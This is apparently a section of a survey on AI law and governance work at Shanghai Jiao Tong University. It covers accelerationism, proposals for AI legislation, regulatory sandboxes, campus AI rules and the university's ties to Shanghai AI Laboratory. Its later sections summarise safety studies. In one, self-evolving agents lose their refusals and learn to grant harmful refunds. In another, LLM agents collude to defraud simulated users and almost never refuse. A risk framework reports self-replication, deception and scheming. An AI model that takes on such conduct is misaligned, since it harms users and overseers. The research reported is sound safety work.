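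Ji starts from two views of machines. Humanists believe that people have something a computer cannot reproduce, such as consciousness or tacit knowledge. Transhumanists and posthumanists believe that machines can do whatever people do, and may one day replace them. Among those who take the second view, Ji distinguishes "normativists", who want strict regulation of AI research, from accelerationists, who want to speed it up. He says little about strict regulation because, he writes, the literature on it is already vast. The scheme has no obvious place for a humanist who wants strict regulation. In *AI 时代的数智治理*, Chen Yun instead distinguishes accelerationists from supporters of "superalignment".

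Ji traces accelerationism to the British philosopher Nick Land. In "Meltdown" (1994), Land described technology and capitalism accelerating each other until modern institutions collapse. Land's "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) built on the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American software engineer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. In their view, a "Cathedral" of media, universities and elites dominates Western democracies. They preferred "neocameralism", a state run like a company by a chief executive. Land thought the freedom to leave such a state mattered more than having a say in it. Ji also discusses effective accelerationism, a movement that arose after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and wants to build human-level AI as fast as possible.

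He sees these ideas at work in Donald Trump's second term as US president. His examples include:

- the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), set up in January 2025 on Elon Musk's advice to cut spending and staff;
- the dismissal of more than 1,300 State Department employees;
- a bill, passed by the House of Representatives in May 2025, to stop states regulating AI for ten years;
- the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and its framework for AI legislation of March 2026.

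Ji's notes document the links between people better than those between ideas and policies. The published texts he cites clearly show Land's debt to Yarvin. A Politico article supports his statement that Yarvin was a prominent guest at a right-wing publisher's party for Trump's inauguration, and an article in The Verge supports his statement that Vice President J. D. Vance has spoken approvingly of Yarvin.

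Ji cites no source for his claims that DOGE put neocameralism into practice and that Michael Anton, a State Department official, brought Yarvin's idea of a Caesar-like leader into the Republican Party. He says that CNN, The New York Times and The Guardian have noticed the Dark Enlightenment's influence on Trump and his aides, but does not identify their articles.

The evidence on AI policy is mixed. Ji writes only that the bill and the two White House documents "more or less" reflect effective accelerationism, and his note to that sentence gives a counterexample. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that US agencies became alarmed and began to intervene. The ban on state regulation also never became law, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The policies Ji lists have more ordinary explanations too.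 American conservatives have long wanted fewer officials and less regulation, and competition with China gives any administration a reason to want faster progress in AI.

Land moved to Shanghai after leaving the University of Warwick in 1998. Ji suggests that Land seems to have found a way out of Western modernity in the city's skyscrapers, smart-city projects and World AI Conference. The conference first met in 2018, six years after Land published "The Dark Enlightenment", so it can only have confirmed what he already thought.

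At the end, Ji asks whether the hallmark of the "Washington Consensus 2.0" in the title might be "broligarchy", a fashionable word in 2025 for the alliance of male technology leaders with the state. His five examples of such leaders include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose model had prompted the government to step in. The original Washington Consensus was a set of market reforms that institutions in Washington urged on developing countries from the late 1980s. A new one would also need a programme that Washington urges on other countries, but Ji describes only who has power within the United States.

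UNU uses "accelerationism" more loosely, for the idea that technology outpaces law and politics. On that definition Ji would be an accelerationist too.

### Fitting the law to the task

Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor at Zhejiang University, spoke at the same Hong Kong forum. His article *中國人工智能立法* (AI Legislation in China, 2026), published in the same issue as Ji's essay, addresses how much control a particular use of AI requires, a practical question that goal alignment leaves open. The article does not discuss Ji's essay.

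Sun splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into its two characters. He uses 能 for capability, meaning what a system can do and how fast, and 智 for judgment, which includes reasoning, explanation and self-correction. He adds a third term, 事, for the task. In his view, many of AI's dangers come from a mismatch among the three. A highly autonomous model that cannot explain its decisions may be acceptable in a game but not in a hospital. A less capable system with clear limits and good explanations could be acceptable in both.

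He therefore wants China's future AI law to begin with this fit, and to treat four groups of uses differently:

- In courts and education, human value judgments come before efficiency.
- In medicine, driving and the military, both capability and judgment must meet strict safety standards.
- In finance and public administration, fairness, audits and due process come before efficiency.
- In media and industry, efficiency may come first, as long as it respects copyright, authenticity and workers' rights.

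The rules would also change as AI passed through four stages, from weak capability and judgment to a fusion of the two.

Sun criticises the EU's AI Act for classifying systems by field of use and effect on rights while leaving capability out of the main categories. This is only partly fair, because the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Sun's four groups are also based on fields, much like the Act's list of high-risk uses. His stages are more original, but he offers no threshold for deciding when a system has moved from one to the next. His description of today's systems as mostly pattern matchers is out of date for the leading models, which now reason well in fields such as mathematics.

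He also accuses people who fear AI of a conjunction fallacy, because they imagine bias, job losses, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together. Several risks are indeed less likely to occur together than any one of them alone, but a regulator also has to worry about the chance that at least one occurs. If five independent risks each had a 20% chance, the chance of all five would be about 0.03%, and the chance of at least one 67%.

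### When to regulate

Legislators also have to decide when to act. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about new technologies, which Shen applies to AI in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*. At first nobody can foresee what a technology will do to society, so early rules tend to be poorly informed. By the time people know, the technology is so embedded that regulators struggle to change it.

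A sandbox can ease the dilemma by letting regulators learn from a small trial before a product spreads. In *静态到敏捷* (From Static to Agile, 2026), Lü Yue and Chen Xu of SJTU and two co-authors compared how AI sandboxes operate in nine countries and found that they differ in legal basis, limits and governance. Using the theory of experimentalist governance, they identified four mechanisms: the authorities set broad goals, participants run their own trials, supervisors collect feedback, and everyone reviews and adjusts the rules.

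These mechanisms closely resemble the steps that Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, the theory's best-known proponents, use to define experimentalist governance. The study therefore illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Comparing procedures also cannot establish whether sandboxes make products safer. That would require comparing outcomes for products tested in a sandbox with outcomes for similar products that were not.

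Lü, Chen and colleagues recommend that China build separate sandboxes for different sectors, score applications against measurable criteria, improve cooperation between the bodies involved, and work towards mutual recognition with other countries. Measurable criteria would fill a gap in the 2022 Shanghai AI Regulation, whose sandbox clause has no entry conditions. Sandboxes suit a diagnostic tool in one hospital better than the most advanced models. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), regulators cannot recall every copy to end the trial.

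Shen argues that governments make Collingridge's dilemma worse when they impose export controls, investment screening, subsidies, data security reviews and sanctions in the name of national security. These measures hold back innovation and make it harder for regulators in different countries to learn from one another. International law sets few limits on what a state may call a security risk, so bias and rivalry can replace careful assessment. Shen is especially critical of the United States and the EU, which he says use human rights and democracy to protect their technological lead. The general argument also applies to China, which reviews data exports on security grounds.

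Shen proposes stronger international law, cross-border communities of technical experts, and more effort by states to shape global rules. The last proposal could undermine the first, because competition between states to write the rules is part of the problem he describes.

Shen and Chenxu suggest a more specific way for countries to share rules. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourages members to base their technical regulations on international standards. If countries agreed on a voluntary AI standard, each could write it into its own binding law without a new treaty. This would give legal force to the kind of technical standards Ji recommends. However, the agreement covers goods, and Shen and Chenxu concede that trade law's division between goods and services suits AI poorly. There is a treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention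 of 2024, but it was not yet in force when they wrote, and it leaves its parties wide discretion with words such as "encourage" and "as appropriate".

They also argue that national rules can shape international ones. They believe the EU's AI Act influenced the Framework Convention, mainly because both grade AI by risk and emphasise human rights and democracy. Their Chinese example is the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and they find some of its ideas in later UN texts. But the Initiative is a diplomatic statement, and they acknowledge that China has not yet written its main points into specific domestic laws. They recommend doing this in the general provisions of China's future AI legislation.

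## The university's own AI rules and its ties to Shanghai AI Laboratory

SJTU also makes AI rules for its own campus. In March 2025, its academic affairs office and graduate school issued a trial code for teaching, *SJTU Guidance on Development and Governance of AI in Education and Teaching* (2025). A university working group drafted the code's 25 articles. Under the accompanying notice, departments are to write more detailed rules within this framework.

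### The teaching rules

The code covers teachers, students, "machines" and the teaching environment, as well as administrators, partner universities and outside suppliers. The duties for machines fall on the people who build and supply them. Developers should report how their algorithms work, where the data came from and how they trained the model (Article 18). AI-generated material should be labelled and traceable (Article 19).

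When designing a course, teachers must set rules for how the class will use AI and prepare risk warnings and an emergency plan. If necessary, they must also file a test report on the choice of platform and the scope and method of use (Article 9). During the course, they should check that students still learn for themselves and that nobody falls behind for lack of skills or equipment (Article 10). Article 5 calls for regular assessment of how staff and students use the tools.

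Article 6 sorts uses of AI into four categories:

| Category | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | High risk, or unanimous opposition from teachers and students | The university puts the use on a prohibition list |
| Limited | Some risk | Specific conditions, with regular reassessment of privacy, learning and compliance |
| Encouraged | Low risk, or broad agreement | The tool must go on file with the university |
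| Open | Near-zero risk, or unanimous agreement that wide use is suitable | The university promotes the tool across campus |

In the official English version of the university's AI rules, encouraged tools must pass an "evaluation process". The Chinese term, 备案, means putting something on file, which is usually a lighter requirement.

The word "or" also allows an app to be both prohibited and open. Suppose every teacher and student in a department agrees that an app suits wide use, but it stores seminar recordings on an insecure server. Their agreement makes the app open, even though it is also prohibited as high-risk. The code has no rule for which test prevails, and its arbitration procedure covers only cases where teachers and students still disagree.

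The code itself contains few bans. Article 17 bars developers from building products for cheating, stealing information or invading privacy, and Article 5 bars experiments that disrupt teaching. The other bans are in the prohibition list, which the university keeps on an internal platform.

The university may take action against teachers who use unfiled or risky tools (Article 9) and students who break a course's AI rules (Article 13), but the code sets no penalties. A university committee and smaller groups in each school oversee the system (Article 20).

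### An essay written with a chatbot

Under Article 11, a history teacher whose students use chatbots for an assessed essay should discuss AI use with the class and then publish the rules, for instance in the syllabus, along with a template for citing AI output. If the syllabus lets students ask a chatbot for objections to a draft, but not have it write paragraphs, that would be a limited use under Article 6.

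The student must follow this rule (Article 13) and label what the chatbot contributed (Article 16). A student who asks the chatbot for objections, answers them unaided and cites it has complied. Pasting in two generated paragraphs breaks the course rule even if the student cites the chatbot, because labelling is a separate duty.

If the teacher only suspects that a chatbot wrote the paragraphs, the university would have to rely on its ordinary rules on academic misconduct, because the code has no standard of proof, no rule on AI-detection software and no appeal for the student. The arbitration in Article 6 decides which category a use belongs to, not whether a student cheated.

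If the syllabus doesn't mention AI, the student still has to label the chatbot's help, but it is unclear whether generated paragraphs are allowed. Much therefore depends on the teacher, who is primarily responsible under Article 9 for how a course uses AI.

### The national ethics review measures

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments adopted trial measures on AI ethics review on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. In the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, Article 9 gives universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies the main responsibility for managing the ethics review of their own AI work.

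Article 9 refers to the 2023 national ethics review measures, which require an institution to set up an ethics committee only if its research touches on ethically sensitive fields. An earlier draft, quoted in Xinmin Evening News (2025), required committees only of institutions able to set one up. Geopolitechs' commentary, by contrast, says that all universities and companies that develop AI must set up ethics committees.

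The measures cover research and development that may pose ethical risks to such things as human dignity, health or public order, so the history essay falls outside them. They would probably apply if SJTU engineers built an AI tutor that tracked students' moods and adapted to them. The project leader would submit the research plan, data sources, algorithms and a risk assessment to the university's committee. Under the general procedure, at least five members would meet, and the committee would normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. The leader would have three working days to appeal. After approval, the committee would generally review the project at least once a year.

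The tutor might also count as a human–machine system with a significant effect on people's emotions. In that case, a government-organised group of experts would have to re-examine the committee's decision, and follow-up reviews would generally take place at least every six months. SJTU is under the Ministry of Education, so it would apply to the central government for the re-examination. The measures give the city's ethics expert committee no role in this process.

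Breaches of the national procedures can bring penalties under other laws, such as the Data Security Law. The teaching code has no comparable quorum, deadlines or penalties. The national procedures may still change, since Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the ministry would first pilot them in selected provincial-level regions.

When several institutions run a project together, the measures allow them to recognise one another's reviews. This could spare SJTU's researchers a second review when they work with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

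### Shanghai AI Laboratory and its ties to SJTU

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute", builds AI models and studies their safety. Gong Zheng, then the city's acting mayor, unveiled it at the World AI Conference on 11 July 2020 (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). In April 2025, the laboratory and the city's science commission issued a funding call for basic research on large models.

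No source names SJTU as a founder of the laboratory. In 2019, however, the university co-founded the similarly named Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute with the city government, according to *Yijing Wang*, a speaker profile from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. Song Haitao heads that institute.

SJTU's formal tie to the laboratory is a cooperation agreement, which the laboratory had signed with seven universities according to its 2021 recruitment brochure. The laboratory had also arranged for researchers to hold posts at both institutions and for each side to recognise the other's academic titles. The brochure names three leading scientists, none of whom it lists as holding a post at SJTU: Tang Xiaoou of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), the laboratory's director and founder of the AI company SenseTime; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who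 headed the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; and Chen Jie, the president of Tongji University.

Wang Yanfeng, an early manager at Shanghai AI Laboratory, may also have held a post at SJTU. CUHK's account of a signing ceremony lists him as an assistant to the laboratory's director but does not give his university. SJTU has an AI professor of the same name, who is probably the same person.

The ties are easier to document among students. OpenDataLab's *Join Our Team*, the recruitment page of one of the laboratory's research groups, lists SJTU among eight universities that train doctoral students jointly with the group. A copy of a recruitment post, *上海 AI Lab × 上交 / 复旦 / 浙大 联合培养博士生招生*, advertises joint doctoral places in AI safety with SJTU, Fudan and Zhejiang universities. The supervisor, Liu Dongrui, is a scientist at the laboratory and has a doctorate from SJTU.

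The university and Shanghai AI Laboratory also worked with SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong to develop INTERN, a model that can perform many vision tasks, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai AI Lab, SenseTime Launch Open-Source General Vision AI Platform*.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

Liu also supervised *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), one of the main joint safety papers. Its first two authors, Shao Shuai and Ren Qihan of SJTU, did the work as interns at the laboratory. They studied agents that improve themselves by retraining their own model, storing memories, making tools or rearranging their workflow. They call it "misevolution" when this self-improvement causes unintended harm.

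To test memory, they had a coding agent do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and record the strategies that worked. They then gave it these notes and asked it for malicious code. To test workflow, they let a search program redesign another coding agent to score better on programming problems. The winning design wrote three answers and combined them.

| | Before | After | After a simple fix |
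|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the workflow test, the combining step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request could be the most harmful one. To fix the problems, the researchers added short instructions telling the first agent to treat its memories as references only and the second agent's combining step to pay attention to safety. Neither agent became as safe as it had been at the start. Each test used a single agent, so the size of the drop in safety may differ for other agents.

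A single event can also change an agent's behaviour. In a customer service simulation, an agent's safety was stable until about round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings.

The researchers tested this kind of shortcut on seven models, using 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had worked before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. No model did so without the memories. But the researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the result shows how models react to a misleading history, not how often they would acquire one.

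Across 25 tests, agents built on eight models also created or reused tools unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The paper's introduction says "over 76%", but 76% was the result for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight. The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the 371 samples. When told to check for safety first, it refused 69%, which suggests that it could often detect the danger but did not check for it unless instructed.

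### Agents that commit fraud together

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a danger posed by groups of AI agents. The lead author, Ren Qibing, lists both SJTU and the laboratory as affiliations, and the other authors come from one or both of them or from Beihang University. The researchers simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, using one mid-sized model, Qwen-2.5-32B, for all the ordinary users. They told the fraudsters to get as many people as possible to transfer money, and let them post in public, send private messages and coordinate in secret.

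They measured how many private conversations between fraudsters and ordinary users ended in fraud, and how many of the ordinary users lost money. Their results include:

| Model playing the fraudsters | Conversations ending in fraud | Users defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 76.5% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |

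Claude was the most persuasive in private, but DeepSeek-R1 found more victims because its agents promoted one another's scams in public. Fraud succeeded more often in longer conversations. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 10.8% of conversations after five rounds to 60.2% after 40.

The models hardly ever refused to take part. Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next most cautious, refused only 0.3% of the time. Warnings in private chats did not reliably help, and fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 did even better when the warnings were present. Every victim was a copy of the same model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many people would fall for the scams. This problem does not affect the refusal rates, though newer models may behave differently.

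### The laboratory's risk framework

The laboratory had already included a test of fraud by groups of agents in its July 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The report applies a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Under the framework, assessors consider where a model is deployed, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. For self-replication, for example, they would consider whether an agent can reach other computers, whether a user or the agent itself might start the copying, and whether the agent can install a working copy.

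"Red lines" in the framework are intolerable outcomes, and "yellow lines" are early warnings. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. Ji wants companies to build governance into their engineering in a similar way, with limits that engineers can test. But most of the models in the report belong to other companies, and the laboratory has no evident power to make them suspend development or deployment.

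For its 2025 report, the laboratory tested 18 models on seven kinds of risk and put none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were also in it for self-replication or for deception and scheming. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. It assigned no zone for fraud by groups of agents, because that risk does not depend on a model's abilities alone.

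Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February 2026 with tests of 13 newer models. They found that a model became dishonest in other areas when as little as 1–5% of its training data was misaligned. Their training method for resisting manipulation reduced shifts in models' opinions by up to 62%. In their hacking tests, models consistently failed tasks that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. That finding was soon out of date, because two months later Anthropic released Claude Mythos, the model that alarmed US agencies.

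The update also examined misevolution and concluded that safety reminders give only superficial protection against it. Shao Shuai co-wrote the update, which lists all its authors under the laboratory's name. Shao and Ren Qihan were also core contributors to *AgentDoG* (2026), a system that monitors agents' actions for safety problems. The joint research with SJTU has therefore contributed to the laboratory's own safety work, although this does not mean that either institution directs the other.

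The *Profile* by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, calls the laboratory "undoubtedly an important player" in Chinese AI safety. Concordia AI has since worked on risk management with other partners. Its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues, lists contributors only from Concordia and Z.AI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University.

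### The missing lawyers

Ji's Center for AI Governance and Law opened one day before the laboratory, at the same World AI Conference. The Communist Party secretaries of the university's law school and its school of electronic engineering both attended, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2020), so the center had links to engineers from the start. But no source describes a role for Ji, his law colleagues or the center in the laboratory's risk framework or reports. The university's documented ties to the laboratory are through engineers and their students.

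The joint research raises legal questions. Shao and colleagues plan to release their software under a licence with an "ethical use clause", which limits the software to academic research, forbids uses that endanger people or computer systems, and makes users responsible for misuse. A law scholar could advise on whether a court would enforce this clause. The paper's acknowledgements mention no legal advice, only support from the laboratory and a grant from China's national science foundation.
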